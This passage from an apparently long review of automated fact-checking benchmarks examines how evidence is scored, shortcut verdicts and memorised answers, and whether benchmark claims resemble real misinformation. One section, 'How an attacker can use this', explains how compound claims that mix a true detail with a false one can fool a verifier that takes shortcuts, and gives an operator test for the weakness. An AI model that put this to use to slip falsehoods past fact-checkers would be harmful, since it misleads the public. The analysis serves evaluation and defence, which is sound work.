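
A model may also remember the answer from training. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) found that models asked to judge legal claims from a supplied text often relied on memorised law instead. They labelled some claims Supported because the claims matched the actual statute, although the supplied passage didn't support them. *MemoReason* (2026) looked for a similar effect in questions about a document. When the document lacked the answer, models seemed more likely to answer anyway if it was about real facts than if it was fictitious, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

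A verdict that a model gives from memory can be correct, and a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true may not mind, but the reader can't check it. The organisers of a 2025 contest based on AVeriTeC used newer claims partly to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training.

### When one part is enough

A verifier doesn't always need the full evidence. Suppose someone changes the year of the car's introduction in the Carpentier claim from 2006 to 2001. The Ford Fusion page is now enough to refute the whole claim, so the verifier can correctly stop there without finding out who drove the car.

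Under the FEVEROUS score, a verifier can get credit for refuting just one part of a false claim, because annotators only had to mark enough evidence to do that. Under the HoVer score, a verifier that refutes the 2001 version from the Ford Fusion page alone gets no credit, because Jiang and colleagues designed their altered claims to need the same pages as the originals.

Some of the 59-point gap on HoVer is therefore not a fault in the verifier, but legitimate refutations can't explain all of it. Half of the claims are Not-Supported, so even if the system had judged all of them correctly without complete evidence, they would account for only 50 points. The other nine points must come from Supported claims, which need every page, so the system correctly accepted at least 18% of the Supported claims without a fact from every page. The true share is probably much higher, because the system is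 unlikely to have judged every Not-Supported claim correctly.

A correct Not-Supported verdict doesn't necessarily mean the verifier has refuted the claim. A verifier that finds nothing relevant and answers Not-Supported gives the same label as one that finds a date that contradicts the claim. A fairer score would require evidence against at least one part of the claim for a Refuted verdict, and evidence for every part for a Supported verdict.

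### PolitiHop: the same gap on political claims

In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) tested verifiers on real claims. Their dataset, PolitiHop, pairs 500 claims with the PolitiFact articles that checked them. Annotators marked sets of sentences, with each set sufficient for a verdict of true, half-true or false. A system had to choose six sentences from an article averaging 28 sentences and give a verdict.

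The best system gave the right verdict for 80.5% of the test claims, but its FEVER score, which also requires the full evidence, was only 24.5%. The score was this low even though the system didn't have to search the web or find the right article. Its verdict accuracy was only 5.5 points higher than the 75% it would have scored by always answering "false".

The number of sentences needed made a big difference. On a set of development claims with fewer irrelevant sentences, the multi-hop system scored as follows:

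| Evidence sentences needed | Right verdict | Right verdict and full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Three or more | 66.1% | 42.4% |

Nearly all the correct verdicts in the first row came with complete evidence, but more than a third of those in the second row did not. Label accuracy fell by 11 points between the two rows and the FEVER score fell by 32, so measuring only label accuracy would miss most of the decline.

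Ostrowski and colleagues also compared this system, which can pass information between sentences, with a version of BERT that judges each sentence separately and takes a weighted average of the results. When both were trained only on PolitiHop, BERT got 76.0% of verdicts right and the multi-hop system got 75.5%, with FEVER scores of 24.5% and 23.5% respectively. The ability to connect sentences made no clear difference, which suggests that a model can get most of these verdicts right without following a chain of evidence.

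Ostrowski and colleagues also tested whether the multi-hop system was just matching names. They replaced the irrelevant sentences with sentences from any PolitiFact article that mentioned at least one of the same people, places or organisations as the evidence. The FEVER score rose slightly on the test set, from 31.0% to 33.5%, while label accuracy fell from 82% to 77%. They conclude that the system is robust to shared names. However, many of the new sentences must have come from articles on other subjects, which probably made them easier to rule out. The system did select evidence more precisely, but again better evidence selection did not coincide with better verdicts.

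### Checking each step

Checking the reasoning behind a correct answer can reveal whether it was lucky. Two 2026 studies do this for question answering, so their figures are not error rates for claim verification.

In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had a model write its reasoning one fact at a time. After each step, a second model checked whether the supplied passages supported it. If not, the second model explained the problem and the first tried again. Average accuracy was 85.6%, 8.8 points higher than for the same models without a checker. Asking a model to check its own steps lowered accuracy slightly. The checker also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, but by only 3.3 points on a sample of 300 questions.

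Kwon and colleagues also removed one of the passages considered necessary for each question, and the models still answered 44.9% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from memory, and some of the removed passages may not have been essential. When the checker could notice the gap and search for more evidence, accuracy rose to 85.8%.

The study also found that for 3% to 14% of the questions in three popular datasets, the team's program could not find a complete path to the answer in the gold passages. Some of these failures may be the program's errors, since it used a language model to extract the facts. Where the program was right, even a careful reader would have to guess or use outside knowledge to answer.

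In *Omanic*, Gu and colleagues asked about each of a question's four steps separately, supplying the correct answers to the earlier steps. When GPT-5.4 reasoned step by step, it got the four steps right 94%, 96%, 93% and 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right on about 66% of questions, but it chose the correct final answer on 71%. Lucky guesses among the four options could explain the difference, but so could errors that cluster on the same questions, so this is weaker evidence of luck than Kwon and colleagues' removal test.

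### Is the annotators' evidence the only good evidence?

The main objection to evidence scores is that annotators don't find every valid source. Pairs of *FEVEROUS* annotators chose identical evidence for only 42% of claims. For another 27%, one annotator chose everything the other did, plus more.

These figures give a rough idea of how a person would do on the evidence half of the FEVEROUS score. Suppose one annotator is the verifier and the other's choices are the gold evidence. The first annotator passes when the two sets are identical or when the first set is the larger one, which should happen in about half of the 27%, for a total pass rate of about 56%. The dataset's baseline found complete evidence for 29% of claims, which is a less poor result if a person would manage only about 56%.

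PolitiHop's annotators also agreed much less about evidence (kappa 0.44) than about verdicts (0.64). One reason is that a compound claim can be wrong in several ways. For example, a viral post said that 20 million Chinese people had converted to Islam after proof that the coronavirus doesn't affect Muslims. PolitiFact pointed out that the post's video predates the outbreak and that Muslims can catch the virus, so two verifiers could correctly reject the post for different reasons.

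This objection applies less to HoVer. People who did their own searching had a HoVer score of 81% on a sample of 100 claims, so they could usually find the required pages. Alternative evidence missing from the dataset can't explain why BERT scored below 15%.

Gold evidence can also be incomplete. In an example from *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), the claim is that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The gold evidence covers her confirmation but not the date, yet the gold label is Supported. A verifier could get full credit for both verdict and evidence without any evidence for the date.

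### Scoring recall, or judging the content

*FEVEROUS* addresses the main objection by scoring only recall, the share of the gold evidence that a verifier finds. It leaves out precision, the share of the verifier's evidence that is in the gold set, so that a verifier doesn't lose points for returning good evidence that nobody had marked. This protects a verifier that finds extra evidence along with the gold evidence, but not one that finds a valid alternative instead.

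AVeriTeC's evidence comes from the open web, where alternative evidence is much more common. The first contest based on it compared evidence by matching words. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports a winning score of 63%, but the organisers later found that the evidence scores barely correlated with human ratings. Two good answers to the same question can share few words, so word matching can fail to match them. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one verifier might find the country's rank in Africa and another the number of litres drunk per person.

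For the second contest, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, had a language model compare the content instead. It splits the gold evidence into separate facts and checks which of them the verifier's evidence supports:

recall = gold facts supported by the retrieved evidence ÷ all gold facts

A correct verdict counts only if evidence recall is above 0.5. The winner scored 33.17%, which doesn't show that verifiers got worse, because the claims and the scoring were new and the systems had to run on one graphics card in an average of a minute per claim.

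The threshold is lenient for compound claims. One AVeriTeC claim is that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The gold evidence includes a high figure for 2007, a lower one for 2017 and a rise in 2018, and the correct label is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". If each answer counts as one fact, a verifier that finds only the first two has a recall of 0.67 and passes. It could get credit for the right label without finding the 2018 rise, which is what makes the claim misleading.

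Content-based scoring still misses some valid alternative evidence. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by its diaspora. The gold evidence ranks it seventh, while a verifier found a source that ranked it sixth. Both rankings contradict the claim, but the scorer treated the difference between them as a mismatch.

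People who rated a sample of evidence from the 2025 contest judged 79% of it mostly or very relevant to the claim, but 41% covered little or none of the gold evidence. The new recall score correlated with the human ratings of coverage at about 0.4, much higher than before but still modest.

*Ev2R* proposes a score that also measures whether another model can reach the correct verdict from the retrieved evidence. This helps in the Nigeria example, but that model might still get the verdict from the claim's wording, which was the original problem. A language model used as a judge can also rely on its memory. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges of question answering by replacing the reference answer with a different one. The judges graded reliably when the new reference agreed with what they had learned in training, but often disregarded the reference when it didn't.

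For a multi-hop claim, the FEVEROUS rule is still the better check that a verifier found the whole chain, provided annotators have marked the main alternatives. Content-based recall suits the open web better, but a threshold of 0.5 is too low to show that a verifier checked every part.

### How an attacker can use this

High label accuracy can make a verifier look trustworthy even if many of its correct verdicts depend on shortcuts. An attacker can write claims for which those shortcuts fail. If a verifier tends to answer Supported once the first page agrees with the claim, the attacker can combine a true detail that the page confirms with a false one that takes another hop to check. In the Carpentier claim, the attacker could keep the car's correct introduction date, which the Ford Fusion page confirms, and name the wrong racing series.

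A verdict that cites evidence for only part of a claim may be more persuasive than one with no source. A reader who follows the citation finds a real page that agrees with that part, and may assume that the verifier checked the rest.

Even a correct verdict can help a propagandist if the evidence is wrong. If a verifier refutes a false claim but cites a page that doesn't contradict it, the person who spread the claim can use the mismatch to dismiss the fact-check.

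An operator can look for this weakness by taking a true claim, removing one of the documents it needs, and running the verifier again. If the verdict is still Supported, it didn't depend on that document.

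## Do benchmark claims resemble the compound misinformation people meet?

Researchers wrote most of the claims discussed so far and made many of them difficult on purpose. Misinformation is often compound too, but people create it for other reasons, so a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a verifier would handle a viral post.

### Puzzles and accusations

A four-hop HoVer claim averages 32 words and punctuation marks. Much of that length comes from replacing names with descriptions, such as "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives" for the Ford Fusion. The political claims that Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) collected from PolitiFact for *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* are about as long, averaging 33, but use the words differently.

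A Facebook post from January 2021 said that Nancy Pelosi had bought Tesla shares worth $1.25 million, and that one day later Joe Biden had ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. The post names everyone involved, so a verifier doesn't need a chain of searches to identify them. But it does have to check the purchase, the amount, the contents of the order and the time between the two events. It also has to recognize the implied accusation of insider trading. PolitiFact found that Pelosi had reported transactions in Tesla stock, but that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policy.

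Benchmark claims and real claims also link their parts differently. In HoVer, a link is either a hyperlink from one Wikipedia page to another or a comparison between two pages' subjects. Real claims often assert a cause, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues classify 11% to 12% of the claims in AVeriTeC as causal.

Real claims can also leave out names, usually because the original audience didn't need them. To check a Nigerian presidential candidate's statement that "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women", a verifier has to work out which country "we" means. It needs the speaker and the date, which a platform can often supply, rather than a series of encyclopedia pages. AVeriTeC's annotators added such missing names to the claims, so the dataset is easier in this respect than the posts it came from.

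### How common are compound claims?

The available counts come from researchers who filtered existing collections for complex claims to use in experiments. Akhter and colleagues filtered the first three collections below to test claim splitting, and Chen and colleagues filtered the fourth.

| Collection | Claims before filter | Claims kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, rumours on Twitter | 1,972 | 423 | 21.5% |
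| MMM-Fact, claims with 6 to 10 sources each | 21,873 | 1,181 | 5.4% |
| COVID-Fact | 4,086 | 163 | 4.0% |
| PolitiFact | 6,859 | 1,494 | 21.8% |

These shares are rough because the filters count verbs and sentences instead of facts. Akhter and colleagues removed claims with "fewer than three verbs and two sentences", but it is unclear from this wording whether a claim had to pass both tests or only one. Chen and colleagues required at least four verbs and dropped claims whose PolitiFact article had no paragraph summarising the reasons for the verdict.

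Counting verbs misses many compound claims. "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author" has only two verbs in one sentence, so neither filter would keep it. "The mayor said she wanted to try to help" has four verbs and would pass Chen and colleagues' filter, although it reports a single statement. This kind of error happened in MMM-Fact, where a language model split the 1,181 "complex" claims into 2,326 parts. That is fewer than two each, so at least 36 of the claims produced no more than one part.

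The collections also differ in content. PHEME contains tweets about five breaking news events, and a tweet that reports an attack may well also give the place and the number of victims. COVID-Fact comes from Reddit, and researchers generated its false claims from true ones. None of the four is a random sample of the misinformation people see, so the range of 4% to 22% mostly shows how much the answer depends on the source and the filter.

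PHEME also gives some indication of how often a real rumour contains one false part among others. According to the dataset summary, 20.3% of the 399 rumours in the final set are false (about 81), but only 8.3% of their 1,169 parts are (about 97). If all the false parts belong to false rumours, a typical false rumour has one false part and two that are true or unverified. However, the paper's error analysis implies that false parts were more than twice as common as the summary reports, which would invalidate this conclusion.

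### What do datasets of real claims contain?

PolitiHop, the set of 500 PolitiFact claims, shows that checking a real claim usually takes more than one piece of evidence. Ostrowski and colleagues report that just 24.8% of its claims need only one sentence of evidence, compared with 83.2% in FEVER. But the evidence for each claim comes from a single PolitiFact article, so every claim has only one hop, and a journalist has already gathered it.

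Chen and colleagues' dataset, ClaimDecomp, breaks down what the journalist checked. Annotators read each claim with PolitiFact's summary of its reasons and wrote yes-or-no questions that the summary answers. The team then examined a sample of these questions. On average, a claim had about two literal questions, which follow from its wording, and one implied question, which takes outside knowledge to think of. The team sorted the implied questions into four groups:

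| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 38.8% | Did Obama's election cause the stock market to crash? |
| Background to the claim | 37.6% | Do mail-in ballots carry a greater risk of fraud? |
| Understanding what the speaker implies | 16.5% | Were Pelosi's stock purchases insider trading? |
| Care with statistics | 7.1% | Does the country with the most gun deaths also have the highest rate? |

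A splitter that works only from the claim will tend to miss these questions. Chen and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model with 3 billion parameters, to write the questions from the claim alone. It recovered 74% of the literal ones but only 18% of the implied ones. When it was also given PolitiFact's summary, the figures rose to 95% and 50%. A current model would probably do better because it has far more information about politics than T5 did, but it would still have to predict which background a fact-checker would consider important.

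Even when the answers are right, counting them does not reliably give the verdict. The team converted the share of "yes" answers into one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which gave a macro-F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.16 for random guessing. The score rose to 0.46 after one author removed irrelevant questions. Some questions also matter more than others. In one case, Biden cited two correct statistics, but PolitiFact rated the claim half true because they came from different periods and could not fairly be compared.

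AVeriTeC is closer to real fact-checking because a verifier has to search the web. Its claims average 2.6 questions each, and a question can depend on the answer to an earlier one, though many don't need to. To check a claim comparing a health commissioner's salary with those of a governor, the vice president and Anthony Fauci, a verifier can look up all four salaries in any order.

The dataset is less useful for studying conjunctions, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to split them. A claim that productivity had risen in both Scotland and Wales, for example, became two claims. Most claims in the dataset are single statements or have parts too closely connected to separate, such as one event causing another. A few conjunctions remain, including one that gives the amounts of vitamin K and vitamin A in a cup of dandelion greens. ChatGPT correctly judged that claim supported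 in 2023 but cited a government statement that didn't exist.

Evidence was hard to find even when the claim named everyone involved. In a sample of 20 claims examined by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, their system's Google searches returned useful evidence for nine. Searching with the annotators' questions would have found the right evidence for 16, so much of the difficulty was in choosing what to ask. They got better questions by prompting a language model with the word "Outrageously", followed by the speaker and the claim, and asking what critics would want to know. Without that hostile tone, the model was less likely to produce questions that could expose a false claim.

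Later systems do better. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several on AVeriTeC's development set, where the best gave the right verdict for 75.2% of claims. But 61.0% of those claims are Refuted, so a program that always gave that verdict would be only 14 points behind. GPT-4o scored 53.2% without any evidence, which is lower than that program would score.

The 2026 FEVER contest added images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of online claims combine text with images or other media, which text-only benchmarks leave out. A genuine photograph with a false caption resembles a compound claim whose parts are true but wrongly connected.

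The winning team scored 0.55 and the organisers' baseline 0.11 on a measure that requires both the right verdict and at least 30% of the annotators' evidence. The test claims average about three questions each, so recovering one piece of evidence out of three meets the evidence requirement. The winner got no credit on any of the roughly 21 claims labelled "not enough evidence". The baseline did best on these, with about four correct.

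The contest doesn't show how many of its claims need a chain of searches. Two teams let each new question depend on earlier answers, and one of them won, but neither compared this method with writing all the questions at once.

The table compares the datasets. The units differ, so a claim with three questions isn't necessarily harder than one that needs two pages.

| Dataset | Origin of claims | Typical amount to check | Where the evidence is |
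|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Written from Wikipedia | One sentence | Wikipedia introductions |
| HoVer | Written from Wikipedia | Two to four pages | Wikipedia |
| PolitiHop | PolitiFact | Nearly three sentences | The fact-check itself |
| ClaimDecomp | PolitiFact | About three questions | The fact-check itself |
| AVeriTeC | 50 fact-checking organisations | 2.6 questions | The web, before the claim's date |
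| AVerImaTeC | Fact-checking articles | About three questions | The web, including images |

### When no page contradicts the claim

Annotators judged each false claim in HoVer against a known set of pages. Real falsehoods often lack such evidence. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that ruled out the claim itself in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to trace the claim to its source or to the reasoning behind it. They rejected five of the remaining six because no trusted evidence supported them.

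One example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. No reliable source had reported that vaccine production would *not* kill sharks. Fact-checkers found that people believed the claim because some vaccines use squalene, an oil harvested from sharks, and refuted it by showing that this reasoning didn't apply to the COVID-19 vaccines. Squalene works like a bridge entity, but the claim doesn't describe it, so a verifier can't find it by working through the claim's phrases one at a time, as it could with a HoVer claim.

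A claim that seems to need only a routine check of two numbers can still require this kind of work. One claim stated that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco were illiterate. Official statistics could not settle this because no comparable figures existed. Fact-checkers rejected the claim because its numbers came from a decade-old document from USAID, the American aid agency.

Glockner and colleagues chose only claims that fact-checkers had rated false or mostly false, so the results don't apply to true claims. They also didn't separate compound claims from simple ones. Their sample is still good evidence that fact-checkers do more than follow links between pages.

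### Reworking true material

Many false claims start from something true. The Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* examined 225 items that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in the first three months of 2020. In 59% of them, somebody had twisted, relabelled or edited existing material, much of it true, and 38% were completely invented. Among the 145 items for which the researchers could find interaction data, the reworked ones attracted 87% of the social media interactions.

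Reworked material isn't always a compound claim. About 24% of the items were images or videos with false descriptions. For example, a photograph of unsold vegan food was said to show panic buying in 2020 but was taken in Texas in 2017. The closest match to a compound claim is the 29% of items that the study calls "misleading content", which mixed some truth with altered or selected details. One widely shared post of medical advice from someone's uncle sensibly recommended washing your hands, but also claimed that a temperature of 26 or 27 degrees would kill the virus.

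That post is a real-world example of a false part mixed in with true ones. The 29% figure covers one subject over three months, and only items that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate. The share of misinformation that is entirely made up may also have changed since then, because AI can now generate convincing images cheaply.

Fact-checkers' ratings are another rough measure of mixed claims. In PolitiHop, 77 of the 500 claims (15%) are rated half true. PolitiFact's definition of that rating covers omissions as well as errors, so some of these claims may contain no false part. Fact-checkers also choose more false claims to check than they once did. Glockner and colleagues collected 20,274 PolitiFact verdicts and found that fewer than 10% of the claims checked in 2021 were true or mostly true.

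The Reuters Institute found that 59% of Twitter posts rated false were still up without a warning when it checked, compared with 27% on YouTube and 24% on Facebook. The study doesn't break these figures down by type of misinformation, so they don't show whether posts that mixed good and bad advice were more likely to stay up.

### The case for artificial claims

Artificial claims are cheaper to check and easier to score. FEVEROUS argues that detailed evidence for real claims can be too expensive to collect, so many datasets omit it or copy it from the fact-checking article. AVeriTeC later collected such evidence, paying annotators €40,835 for 4,568 finished claims, or about €9 each. HoVer paid crowd workers an average of 12 cents per task, though each claim took several tasks.

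With an artificial claim, researchers also know which pages the verifier should find. Scoring evidence for real claims is much less exact. When two sets of AVeriTeC annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their questions and answers matched with an average score of 0.22. The recommended pass mark for a verifier was 0.25, so a competent person would often have failed. The 2026 contest used a language model to compare evidence instead, but its scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of how much of the gold evidence a verifier had covered, while the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.5.

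HoVer's longer and shorter versions of the same statement also let researchers change one thing at a time. Two viral posts of different lengths would also differ in subject and in the quality of the available sources. Jiang and colleagues defend their long, awkward claims by comparing them to the logic puzzles in aptitude tests, which measure reasoning even though people rarely meet them elsewhere.

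Benchmark claims are a good stand-in for real misinformation only if skill at checking them carries over to real claims. Ostrowski and colleagues tested this by training their multi-hop system on FEVER before training it on PolitiFact claims. The FEVER training didn't help, but training on more PolitiFact claims did. FEVER is a weak test, since most of its claims need only one sentence of evidence and its subjects and verdicts differ from PolitiFact's. Training on HoVer first would be a fairer test.

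Schlichtkrull and colleagues also point out that false artificial claims are usually made by altering a true sentence, which makes the source much more likely to contain a contradiction. FEVER and HoVer have no verdict for a claim that is accurate but leaves out something important, so a verifier could check four-hop claims reliably and still accept "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed.

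The critics are right that a HoVer score is a poor estimate of performance on real misinformation. It is still useful for finding which stage of a verifier fails, and for security testing, because an attacker can write a four-hop claim even if ordinary users seldom do. To know how a verifier will perform in public, developers also need to test it on real claims, scoring each part of a claim and the questions it implies.

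### Do people write compound claims to fool verifiers?

The attacks with measured results, from the FEVER 2.0 contest to DECEIVE-AFC, are researchers' experiments. None of the studies of real claims above documents anyone else making a claim compound to get past an automated check, but they weren't designed to detect this. AVeriTeC records who made a claim, when and where, but not why. The Reuters Institute looked for apparent motives but warns that they are difficult to judge from content alone, because people may share misinformation out of sincere belief, political loyalty or a wish to provoke.

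Ordinary persuasion is the more likely explanation for many of these claims. PHEME dates from 2016 and the PolitiFact claims go back to 2007, while FEVER appeared in 2018. The people who wrote the early claims were trying to convince readers, and a true detail or a suggestive date makes a claim more convincing whether or not a machine is checking it.

Deliberate evasion would also be hard to recognise from a single post, because a true detail added to fool a verifier looks the same as one added to persuade a reader. A platform could find better evidence in its records. If an account kept reposting a rejected claim, changing only the details around the falsehood until the verifier accepted it, that would be a strong sign that the writer was testing the system.
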